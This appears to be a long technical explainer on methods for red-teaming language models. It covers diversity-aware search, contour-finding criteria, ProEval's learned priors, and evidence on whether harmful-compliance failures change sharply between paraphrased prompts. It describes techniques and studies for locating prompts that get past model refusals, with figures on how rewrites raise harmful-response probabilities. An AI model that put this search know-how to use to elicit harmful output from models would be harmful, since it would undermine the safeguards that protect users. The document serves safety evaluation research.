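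The safety experiment used 13 harm topics, but the judge gave each response a single safety score, so the experiment compares ways of finding varied failures and has no Pareto front across harm categories. Each search ran for two hours, or roughly 900 tests, and the team repeated it six times for each of six models. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms) of 0.79 on 1,000 labelled exchanges.

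To measure variety, the team pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. Coverage is the percentage of clusters that a method reached:

| Target model | Failures: STELLAR (no diversity) | Failures: STELLAR-D | Failures: random | Coverage: STELLAR | Coverage: STELLAR-D | Coverage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 45 | 21 | 35 | 44 | 45 |
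| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412 | 230 | 198 | 63 | 73 | 70 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99 | 77 | 51 | 56 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 77 | 58 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 155 | 44 | 21 | 25 | 33 | 54 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 269 | 199 | 96 | 63 | 73 | 72 |

The pattern resembles the one in the car park, this time with language models. The search that cared only about failing found the most failures and bunched them together. Adding diversity raised average coverage from 50% to 60% and cut the number of failures, by more than two thirds for GPT-OSS-120B. Random sampling averaged 65%. (The paper's text reports no significant difference in failure counts between STELLAR and the diversified versions on this task. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures for GPT-4o, which average 216 and 96 with spreads of only 17 and 9.)

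Sorokin and colleagues also tested two in-car navigation assistants and two that control functions such as windows and heating. STELLAR-DS, however, had the best average coverage on both navigation systems. On the open-source one, it averaged 86%, against 82% for random sampling. Over all five systems, the two methods tied at 78% coverage, and STELLAR-DS usually found more failures.

The way the team calculated coverage also favours random sampling. To compare variety fairly, the team drew a sample of the same size from each method's failures, based on the method that found the fewest. For GPT-OSS-120B, that meant comparing about 20 of STELLAR's 155 failures with nearly all of the 21 that random sampling found. This is a sensible way to measure how varied a typical handful of failures is. But a red team that tests for two hours keeps all 155, and those may well cover more clusters in total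 than the 21 do.

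## How can tests be chosen to map where a model fails?

Even a varied collection of failures doesn't show how far each kind of failure extends. Suppose a developer retrains the target model to fix P1 and wants to check the fix on every prompt that used to cause a failure. Most of those prompts are untested, so the developer needs a map of the failure region.

With a limited budget, the surrogate has to predict most of the map. It labels every prompt in the pool as failing or safe, and a good test corrects those labels or makes them more certain. Engineers call this contour finding because they look for the line where some quantity, such as the force on a part, crosses a limit. Most of the evidence comes from their computer simulations, which have only a few numerical inputs. The exception is ProEval, a framework for evaluating language models.

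### Three criteria, three different tests

For a single category, the surrogate predicts a mean severity $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each prompt. The probability that the severity reaches the threshold of 0.5 is

$$p = \Phi(t), \qquad t = \frac{m-0.5}{s},$$

where $t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds the threshold.

The simplest criterion is to test the prompt with the highest $p$. It finds many failures, but in the glass-design problem of Malkomes and colleagues it left large gaps in coverage of the target region.

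A team that wants a map can instead test the prompt whose label is least certain. The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It falls to zero as the surrogate's predicted probability $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis adapted expected improvement to contours in 2008. In their version, a score counts as an improvement if it lands near the threshold, within $\alpha$ standard deviations of it. The improvement is $\alpha^2s^2-(f-0.5)^2$ inside that band and zero outside it. Writing the unknown score as $f=m+sZ$, as before, gives an average of

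$$\text{EI}_{\text{contour}} = s^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(\alpha^2-(t+Z)^2,\ 0\bigr)\bigr].$$

The expectation depends only on $t$, as entropy does, but the value also includes the factor $s^2$. If two prompts have the same failure probability and one has twice the standard deviation, that one gets four times the value.

To compare the criteria, take U and V from the earlier examples and add a candidate X, which resembles several tested prompts that scored about 0.5:

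| Candidate | Prediction in A | Failure probability | Entropy (bits) | Contour improvement, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| V | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.485 |
| X | 0.5 ± 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.008 |

Each criterion picks a different prompt. U is the best choice for a team that just wants another failure. X has the highest entropy, but the team already knows that X will score about 0.5, so testing it would show little beyond which side of the line it falls on. V has nearly as much entropy and could be anything from harmless to severe, so the team would learn much more about an unexplored part of the pool from testing it. Contour improvement ranks V far ahead because V's standard deviation is large. It also ranks U slightly above X, which is odd for a criterion meant to find the boundary.

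Language models, unlike most simulators, can respond differently each time they receive the same input. The standard deviation $s$ should therefore describe only uncertainty about a prompt's average severity, excluding the random variation between responses. If the team includes that variation, a prompt whose responses fail half the time will keep an entropy of one bit however often the team tests it.

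### One boundary per category or one for all

With several categories, a team can map each category's boundary separately or map only the boundary of the whole failure region. For separate maps, it adds up the categories' entropies. For a single map, it takes the entropy of $q=1-(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, the probability that the prompt fails in at least one category. Both calculations assume that the predictions for A and B are independent.

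| Failure probability in A and B | Probability of any failure | Entropy, separate boundaries | Entropy, one boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.97 and 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.00 |

The first prompt almost certainly fails, so a team looking for failures would send it well before the prompt at (0.5, 0.5). A team drawing separate maps would send the (0.5, 0.5) prompt well before the first, because it has 2 bits of uncertainty to resolve and the first has only 0.34.

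The two kinds of map also lead to different tests. The prompt at (0.97, 0.5) is worth testing if the team wants to know where category B's failures end. It would add almost nothing to the single map, because it almost certainly fails in A regardless of the result in B. For the single map, the first choice is (0.3, 0.3), because its two modest risks combine to give about an even chance of some failure. A developer who plans a separate fix for each harm needs separate maps, but one map is enough if the developer will block any prompt that causes any failure.

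Correlation between the categories changes these figures. If the two harms always occur together, the prompt at (0.5, 0.5) has one bit of entropy in total, because one result determines the other. If the prompt always produces exactly one of the two harms, it is certain to fail and has no entropy on the single map. A joint surrogate can account for these correlations.

All the contour-finding experiments below have a single output, so neither extension has experimental support yet.

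### Why entropy searches bunch up

X shows a weakness of entropy that gets worse as testing goes on. P2 scored exactly 0.5 in both categories. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that scores have a prior mean of 0.3 and a prior standard deviation of 0.3, with no noise. A paraphrase of P2 whose scores have a correlation of 0.99 with P2's then has a predicted score of 0.498 ± 0.042 in each category and a total entropy of 2.00 bits. A prompt unlike anything tested has a predicted score of 0.3 ± 0.3 in each category and a total entropy of 1.63 bits. If it chose by entropy, the team would therefore send the paraphrase, then perhaps another, and learn almost nothing from either.

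Entropy measures only what a test reveals about the tested prompt. A more complete criterion would calculate how much each test is expected to reduce uncertainty about all the labels. Several published methods do this by averaging over a set of reference points, but the averaging is slow, and the points can miss a small failure region. If 0.01% of the input space fails, a thousand random reference points will include an average of 0.1 failures.

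Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, kept the simple entropy formula but changed how they search for its highest value. Their method first scatters a few candidates over the input space, about ten for each input dimension, and picks the one with the highest entropy. It then adjusts that candidate step by step until its entropy stops rising. Because there are so few candidates, the best one is often near a different part of the boundary from last time, or in an area with little data. The chosen tests have slightly lower entropy than the highest possible, but they explore more of the boundary.

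The method fills a batch one test at a time. After each pick, it updates the surrogate's uncertainty as if the test had already been run, but it doesn't change the predicted means until the real results arrive. This works for the same reason that batching works in Bayesian red teaming.

Cole and colleagues compared their method with six others, including that of Ranjan and colleagues, on three artificial functions. They ran each comparison 30 times:

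| Function | Inputs | Separate failure regions | Share of space that fails | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin-Hoo | 2 | 2 | about 1% | 30 |
| Ishigami | 3 | 6 | about 0.01% | 200 |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 2 | about 0.1% | 500 |

Each map was scored on sensitivity, the share of true failures that the surrogate labelled as failures, and on how accurately it estimated the size of the failure region. On Branin-Hoo, all the methods ended with similar sensitivity. On Hartmann-6, the entropy method had high sensitivity, and its error in size was nearly ten times smaller than the others'. On Ishigami, Ranjan's criterion had the highest average sensitivity but a far larger error in size. This suggests that its surrogate labelled too much of the space as failing, which raises sensitivity but also adds false alarms. A team that reports sensitivity for its own map should therefore report false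 alarms as well.

The entropy method was also much faster. It took 4.4 minutes to choose all the Hartmann-6 tests, while the other methods took 59 to 428 minutes, though some of the gap may be because the programs were in different languages. Choosing tests in batches of ten cut the entropy method's time to under a minute and produced maps of about the same quality.

Batches mattered more in their practical case, a simulation of a rock hitting a NASA spacesuit. Each run took 18 hours on ten processor cores, so it is more like a long agent task than a chatbot reply. After 40 initial runs, Cole and colleagues chose 160 more in batches of ten. If the runs in each batch are done in parallel, the 160 take 12 days instead of 120. The chosen runs clustered around the damage threshold, as intended, but the map can't be checked because nobody knows the true failure region.

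### Choosing from a front of criteria

Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, call the coarse search "sensible but ultimately ad hoc" and deal with the bunching more directly. They calculate the entropy and predictive standard deviation of every candidate, then pick the next test at random from the Pareto front for these two quantities.

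Among the three candidates above, X has the highest entropy and V has the highest standard deviation, so both are on the front. U is not on the front because V scores higher on both measures. The team would toss a coin to choose between X and V.

This front differs from the Pareto front over harm categories because its two axes represent reasons for running a test, not severity. A prompt can be on it because the team knows nothing about that prompt, even if it later turns out to be harmless. The front also consists of untested prompts and changes after every result.

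One advantage of the rule is that the team doesn't have to decide how many bits of entropy are worth a given amount of standard deviation. With several harm categories, it's better to add up the entropies across categories and combine the standard deviations in the same way, which keeps the front small. If each category had its own entropy and standard deviation, six categories would make twelve criteria. Nearly every candidate would then be on the front, so picking from it at random would be almost the same as picking at random from the pool.

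Booth and colleagues generate new candidates instead of searching a fixed pool. They connect the tested points into triangles, then place one candidate at the centre of each triangle, in the gap between tests, and others beyond the outer edges. In more dimensions, the triangles become higher-dimensional shapes and their number grows very quickly. Booth and colleagues say that eight dimensions is about the limit for their software unless there are few tests.

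This step is infeasible for red teaming because a prompt embedding has hundreds of dimensions. A team with a pool of prompts could skip it and calculate both criteria for every prompt in the pool. That would remove the computing problem, but candidates would no longer be guaranteed to lie far from earlier tests.

In their main experiments, the surrogate is a deep Gaussian process, which is better suited to functions that are flat in some places and steep in others. They tested the method on two kinds of artificial function and on a simulation of air flowing past a wing section at near the speed of sound. The simulation had seven inputs, and a run counted as a failure if the ratio of lift to drag was below 3. Starting from 100 spread-out runs, the method produced a better map with 200 runs in total than a fixed design did with 500, which saved nearly 12 hours of computing.

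On the artificial functions, the deep surrogate with Pareto selection had the highest sensitivity, above both an ordinary Gaussian process with the same selection rule and the method of Cole and colleagues. On one function with five inputs, the entropy search sometimes did worse than a fixed design because its tests clustered.

These comparisons are better evidence for the deep surrogate than for the Pareto rule. The two versions with Pareto selection differ only in their surrogate, so the gap between them is due to the surrogate. No experiment compares the Pareto rule with plain entropy with everything else held fixed, and the wing simulation included no other adaptive method. Booth and colleagues expect that simpler entropy searches may do better when the failure region is very small or has a simple boundary. A well-defended language model could easily have a very small failure region.

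### Learning from other models' results

Both engineering methods rely on distances between inputs, which are a weak guide when the inputs are prompts. ProEval, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, can also use raw embeddings, but these performed poorly in its estimation tests. Its most accurate version ignores the wording of prompts and uses data on which other models failed on them.

Huang and colleagues start with a table of results from earlier models on the same prompts, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The share of earlier models that failed a prompt becomes its prior mean, and the covariance between two prompts' columns replaces the kernel. Take four earlier models and three prompts:

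| Earlier model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each prompt has a prior mean of 0.5. Prompt 1 has a correlation of 1 with Prompt 2 and −1 with Prompt 3. If a new model fails Prompt 1, the surrogate predicts (ignoring noise) that it will also fail Prompt 2 and pass Prompt 3. One test therefore determines all three labels, even if the prompts share no wording.

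This prior can't represent failures that no earlier model had, which are the ones a red team would most like to discover. If every earlier model passed a prompt, its prior mean and variance are both 0, so the surrogate predicts with certainty that the new model will pass too. It would keep predicting a pass even after the team had seen the new model fail on that prompt.

For prompts without earlier results, ProEval uses embeddings, either raw or adjusted by a small neural network. The network learns from earlier results on other prompts which differences in wording go with differences in failure.

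The prior is only useful if the earlier models resemble the target. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks and builds the prior from the target's own group. If that group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. In one experiment, choosing the wrong pair of earlier models made the error up to 100 times larger. A brand-new model has no results on other benchmarks and so can't be grouped, so Huang and colleagues built its prior from all the earlier models.

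### Estimating an average

ProEval has two selection rules. The first is for estimating a model's average score, which is a different task from mapping. It picks the test that most reduces the variance of the estimated average. If $c(x,x')$ is the covariance that remains between two prompts after the tests so far, and $\tau^2$ is the noise variance, the reduction is

$$\frac{\bigl(\text{average of } c(x,x') \text{ over the pool}\bigr)^2}{c(x,x)+\tau^2}.$$

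The rule picks prompts whose results are good predictors of the results on many other prompts. Since the formula contains no scores from the target model, the team can choose every test in advance and run them all at once. The choice depends on how earlier models behaved, but it does not adapt to the target model.

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine benchmarks with 700 to 2,000 questions each. Five cover mathematics, reasoning, images and law. The other four concern safety, but they use the model as a judge and count a failure when its label disagrees with human raters. None of the nine measures whether a model itself produces harmful output.

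The baselines were random sampling and four methods that use a simple surrogate to choose tests and then correct for the uneven sampling. The table gives the error in the estimated average for four of the models after testing 1% of each benchmark, averaged here over the nine benchmarks:

| Target model | Random sampling | Learned prior, random tests | Learned prior, chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
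| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.103 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the gain comes from the prior, and choosing the tests well adds less. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the prior gives no improvement unless the team also chooses the tests. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models the grouping step flags as unusual, had an error of 0.298 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with the learned prior and chosen tests, compared with 0.063 with random sampling. The abstention rule should prevent this kind of mistake.

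The paper's main claim is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests to get within one percentage point of the true average. That figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers could check when ProEval reached this accuracy only because they had the full results. A team in the middle of testing wouldn't have those results, so it couldn't tell when its estimate was that close.

The paper also proves that the estimate is unbiased and bounds its error, but the proof assumes there are many more earlier models than tests. The experiments didn't meet this assumption, since they used at most 15 earlier models and 7 to 20 tests, so the evidence for the method is its measured error.

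### Finding failures

The second rule looks for failures. It discards every prompt whose predicted severity is too low and then tests the most uncertain of the rest:

$$\text{value}(x) = \begin{cases} s^2(x) & \text{if } m(x)+\beta s(x)\ge 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\beta=0$, a prompt needs a failure probability of at least 0.5 to remain a candidate. U and X qualify, and U goes first because its standard deviation is larger. With $\beta=0.5$, the minimum probability falls to 0.31, so V also qualifies and goes first. A small change in $\beta$ can therefore shift the search from near-certain failures to prompts whose outcomes are uncertain. With several harm categories, a team could apply the same minimum to the probability of failure in at least one category.

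ProEval can also write new tests. It gives a language model the prompts with the highest values as examples and asks for a harder prompt that shares their features. The new prompts tend to copy the subject of the examples, so another version sorts the pool into topics and chooses one for each new test, based on how often the topic has produced failures and how rarely it has come up. The language model then applies the examples' pattern to that topic.

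These experiments used two kinds of question, yes-or-no reasoning in the style of StrategyQA and school mathematics in the style of GSM8K. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. Each method had 100 tests, and the researchers repeated each run ten times. The diversity score combines the spread of topics with the spread of embeddings, and higher is better. The selection methods shown here all use raw embeddings:

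| Method | Reasoning: failure rate | Reasoning: diversity | Mathematics: failure rate | Mathematics: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Selection from the pool | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Writing without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Writing from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Writing from selected examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
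| Writing from selected examples, by topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Selection from the pool raised the failure rate about threefold on reasoning and fourfold on mathematics, but slightly reduced diversity. Selected examples also made the written questions much harder, especially in mathematics.

The benefit of choosing topics is less clear. On reasoning, it raised diversity only from 0.71 to 0.74 and lowered the failure rate from 40.3% to 26.0%, below the rate for unguided writing. The paper nevertheless reports that its methods consistently beat unguided writing on all five target models in a further test, when they did so only on the other four. With GPT-5 as the target, the topic version with adjusted embeddings produced failures on 18.9% of reasoning questions, compared with 5.1% for unguided writing.

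The experiments omit the obvious baseline of sending the questions that earlier models failed most often. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a static ranking of that sort explained much of the apparent benefit of adaptive search, and it could do the same here.

Some of the recorded failures may also come from bad questions, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the questions and the reference answers. The authors checked 80 questions by hand and found that 90% of the reference answers were right. On the eight questions with wrong reference answers, the target model never gave a correct answer with sound reasoning, so the authors conclude that the reported failure rates are, if anything, too low. Eight questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. One of the printed examples of a failure asks how many jelly beans go in each bowl when someone splits the remainder equally between two, and the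 answer is 42.5, which is not a whole number of jelly beans.

ProEval's stated aim is to map the whole failure region, but its experiments measure how many failures it finds and how varied they are. They don't check whether ProEval's surrogate labels untested prompts correctly, which the engineering studies did by measuring sensitivity. This check would have taken little extra work, because the researchers already had results for every question in the pools.

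## Do language models fail in discontinuous regions?

A map of the failure region relies on neighbouring prompts having similar scores. An engineer can check this for a simulator by changing an input, such as speed, by smaller and smaller amounts. This check isn't possible for a sentence, because text has a smallest possible edit.

### What a jump means for text

A function is discontinuous at a point if its value still jumps however close to that point you look. No prompt has other prompts arbitrarily close to it, and you can always draw a smooth curve through a finite set of scores, so continuity only means something once the team has placed its prompts in a continuous space. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explicitly describes harm scores as smooth across a sentence embedding or a two-dimensional map of prompt styles, not across the text itself.

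In practice, the question is whether severity changes sharply between prompts with similar embeddings, and what counts as sharp depends on the surrogate. Researchers usually report closeness as cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.85 is a distance of about 0.55. Suppose one prompt scored 0.1 and a neighbour at that distance scores 0.9, with the prior mean and standard deviation both 0.3, as before. A surrogate with a length scale of 1 would have predicted 0.13 ± 0.15 for the neighbour, so the result is five standard deviations too high. With a length scale of 0.25, it would have predicted 0.28 ± 0.30, and the result is only about two standard deviations too high.

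A target model's internal calculation can be continuous and still switch from refusing to complying over a very short distance. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model works on a matrix of continuous numbers computed from the prompt, but that safety-trained models tend to either refuse or comply, with little in between.

The embedding may also be a poor guide to harm. In *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025), prompts optimised to bring out risky behaviour had a sentence-embedding similarity above 0.88 to their harmless originals. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) finds that simple features of style rank responses by safety better than closeness to the average safe response does. That result is for embeddings of responses and may not hold for prompts.

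### Edges, pockets and false jumps

A sharp edge separates a large failing region from a large safe one, so most prompts behave like their neighbours, and only those near the edge are hard to predict.

Failures scattered in many small patches are much harder for a surrogate to predict, because a failing prompt may have mostly safe neighbours, and testing those neighbours wouldn't reveal the failure.

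Some apparent jumps in severity between similar prompts are false. The target model's responses may have differed by chance, or a pass/fail judge may have turned a small difference into a large one. For example, if average severity rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.55 across a group of prompts, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 will produce a jump in the middle.

Repeating the same prompts exposes false jumps caused by randomness. To tell an edge from pockets, the team also has to test more neighbours.

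### Why an average can be smoother than a single response

Suppose two neighbouring prompts fail with probabilities $p$ and $q$. If the team sends each once, the chance of getting one pass and one failure is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p).$$

If two prompts have average results of $p=0.45$ and $q=0.55$, a single independent test of each gives different results with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)=0.505$. About half the time, the team would see one prompt score 0 and the other 1, even though their averages differ by only 0.1.

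Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose the first word of a response has a 51% chance of beginning a refusal and a 49% chance of beginning a compliant answer. A small change to the prompt's wording might reverse those figures. At temperature 0, the response would then switch from refusing to complying, while the average over many randomly sampled responses would barely change.

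Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured the probability of harmful continuations even when a model's most likely response is a refusal. They built a tree of likely continuations for each prompt, eight tokens (words or pieces of words) long, with at most two branches at each step. They judged every path and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. On 100 harmful requests, four small open models produced no harmful responses when they always took the most probable token, but the measured harmful probability was 0.211 for Mistral 7B and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three. Across 540 combinations of request and attack template per model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.73 with the failure rate in 100 sampled responses. The measure is rough because eight tokens cover only the opening of a response, but it detects differences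 that can't be seen from a single refusal.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a test of 256 prompts with 16 random seeds each, in which 57% of prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% did for some seeds and 2% did for every seed. Nearly all the prompts that ever produced an unsafe image would therefore have looked safe on some runs.

Judges also add jumps to the measured results. When Larsen scored the same Llama 3.1 8B responses with a different judge, the share of prompts with inconsistent results rose from 27.3% to 32%.

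Averaging over repeated responses to the same prompt reduces random variation in the measured failure rate, but it can't make the underlying probability of failure change smoothly between similar prompts. If a model fails on one prompt 1% of the time and on its paraphrase 60% of the time, more repeats will only measure that jump more precisely.

### Ordinary rewrites can change the probability a lot

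The best evidence of real jumps comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability of a harmful response to each prompt instead of recording one response. They started with 313 harmful requests with no special attack wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them at temperature 0, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples.

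Sampling every prompt 10,000 times is slow, so they used importance sampling. They altered the target model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sampled responses from that version and corrected for the difference. For $k$ responses $y_i$ to prompt $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_i\mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

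where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the target to produce a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside red team couldn't use it on a closed model.

They then had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 requests. (Grok-3 refused to rewrite the other four.) The rewrites could shift the harmful probability by several orders of magnitude. These are three of the printed examples, each comparing a request with the worst of its 25 rewrites:

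| Target model | Original | Worst rewrite | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00000014 | 0.0014 | 10,000 | 0.0014 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 | about 200,000 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | about 2,000 | 0.45 |

Whether the Llama example is a jump depends on the scale. A surrogate that predicts average severity from 0 to 1 would rate both prompts as safe, with almost no error. But a million queries would produce an average of 0.14 failures with the original prompt and 1,400 with the rewrite. The other two examples are large jumps on either scale.

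The worst of 25 rewrites overstates the effect of a typical one. Angell and colleagues used ordinary sampling to check whether it also ranked worst only because its estimate was too high by chance. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 responses each to the original and its worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. Chance errors in the estimates therefore don't explain the differences, at least for these small models.

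It's less certain that they are differences between near neighbours. Angell and colleagues found the rewrites generally equivalent in meaning, but didn't report embedding distances. At least one printed rewrite leaves out half of the original request. Angell and colleagues also didn't separate the results by harm category.

### Most apparent jumps did not survive human checks

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, controlled the distance more carefully and tested much more capable models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To check safety claims in the developers' documentation, they took 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and changed them automatically, for example by substituting words, adding or deleting modifiers, paraphrasing, or replacing one identity group with another. Except for the identity changes, every rewrite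 had to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 to the original.

The two models refused 94 and 93 of the original requests. Three automatic judges voted on the responses to 1,836 rewrites and flagged 312 apparent cases of a model refusing the original but complying with the rewrite. Three people reviewed each case and confirmed only 19 in which the rewrite kept the harmful intent and the model complied.

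The results differ greatly between kinds of harm. Here, each rewrite counts once for every model that refused its original:

| Domain | Rewrites tested | Flagged by the judges | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 1,225 | 209 (17.1%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Harmful and violent content | 1,244 | 43 (3.5%) | 13 (1.0%) |
| Mental health and self-harm | 948 | 60 (6.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |

According to the human verdicts, most of the jumps were in violent content, but a team that relied on the automatic judges would conclude that fairness had by far the most.

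Random variation in the model's responses doesn't explain the false alarms. When Moshood and colleagues sent the flagged rewrites four more times, the judges marked about 80% of the new responses as compliant too. In 159 of the 312 cases, the reviewers decided that the rewrite had lost the harmful intent, so the model may have been right to answer. In most of the other cases they assessed, they found that the model hadn't really complied. Repeating a test would therefore have made many false jumps look more convincing.

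In a separate sample of 150 rewrites, 89% kept the original intent, compared with 28% of the flagged rewrites. Checking randomly chosen rewrites can therefore make a set of apparent failures look much more reliable than it is.

The 19 confirmed cases came from 11 of 167 model-request pairs (6.6%). Real jumps seem uncommon among rewrites at this distance, but they occur in current models. The count may be too low, because people reviewed only the cases that the judges flagged. The study also removed rewrites that shared too many words with the original, so it doesn't cover the smallest edits.

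### Maps with a plateau, fragments and no failures

Munshi and colleagues tried to map the failure region directly. They placed each prompt on a 25-by-25 grid according to how indirect it was and how much authority its writer claimed. They filled the grid with a search like Rainbow Teaming's, using 15,000 queries per model, and gave each prompt its highest score across ten harm categories.

The three main maps look very different. For Llama 3 8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells scored above 0.5, forming a plateau with a few narrow gaps. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of the 227 filled cells scored above 0.5, with safe and failing cells mixed together. GPT-5-Mini had no cell above 0.5, although the search filled 72% of its grid.

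The method could produce the mixed map even if there were no pockets. Each cell shows only its worst prompt, so a cell can look more dangerous simply because the search tried more prompts there. Prompts in neighbouring cells may concern unrelated topics, because topic isn't one of the two coordinates. The scoring also seems to give half its weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes, which would make a score jump whenever a vote changed.

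The paper estimates a Lipschitz constant (the greatest change in severity per unit of distance) of 6.75 for Llama 3 8B. At that rate, severity could rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.15, or fewer than four cells if distance is measured on the grid. The estimate can't show that severity is continuous, because any finite set of separate points has a finite steepest slope. The paper calls the surfaces smooth, but it also reports abrupt shifts at particular levels of claimed authority.

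### Evidence that failures are predictable

Bayesian red teaming beat random sampling on all five of its prompt pools, and ProEval learned from other models' failures. Neither could have happened if failures had no pattern. Munshi and colleagues also found overlap between models. They compared the archives of five further models in pairs, and each pair had a Jaccard similarity (shared cells divided by all cells in either archive) of 0.48 to 0.69. Some of that overlap may come from using the same search on every model.

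Angell and colleagues predicted risk across a set of prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose probability of producing harmful output is at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But this method doesn't identify which prompts will fail, and it would work even if failures had no pattern in the embedding. They also split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups.

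The strongest opposing evidence is about wrong answers rather than harm. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested six kinds of rewrite on 500 multiple-choice questions. They predicted which rewrites would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On questions and kinds of rewrite left out of its training data, the predictor ranked a rewrite that caused a wrong answer above one that didn't 95% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 4 31B.

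The predictor used the model's preference for the right answer on the original question and two measures of how the rewrite changed the model's internal state. For Qwen, the preference alone reached 87%. This suggests a boundary between right and wrong answers, because rewrites most easily changed the answer when the model was already close to a wrong one. The two internal measures are less useful to a red team, since they require access to the model's internals and a run of the rewritten prompt.

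Even so, small changes to a question often made individual failures disappear. In a later experiment on reasoning questions, Hu and colleagues put the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four.

These results suggest that failures cluster enough for a surrogate to find promising areas, but that the surrogate can be badly wrong about a particular paraphrase. It is still unclear how often these errors occur near the edge of a cluster and how often they occur in isolated pockets.

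### Measuring jump size against distance

To measure this, a researcher could take requests from each harm category and write versions at several embedding distances from the original, including very small edits. People would check that each version kept the original intent. The researcher would then sample many responses to each prompt and have a judge score them on a graded scale, and people would check a subset of the scores.

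For category $c$, let $\bar{s}_c(x)$ be the average severity of $n$ responses to prompt $x$, and $v_c(x)$ their variance. The size of the jumps at distance $h$ is then

$$\gamma_c(h)=\tfrac12\,\text{average}\left[\bigl(\bar{s}_c(x)-\bar{s}_c(x')\bigr)^2-\frac{v_c(x)+v_c(x')}{n}\right],$$

where the average covers all pairs of prompts about $h$ apart. The last term removes the difference expected from random responses alone. Geologists use a similar curve, called a variogram, to describe how measurements such as ore content vary with distance.

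The shape of the curve at short distances would help distinguish the patterns. If severity is smooth, halving the distance cuts $\gamma_c$ to about a quarter. If there is a sharp edge, halving the distance cuts $\gamma_c$ to about half, because half as many pairs fall on opposite sides of the edge. If the pockets are smaller than the shortest distance tested, $\gamma_c$ hardly falls.

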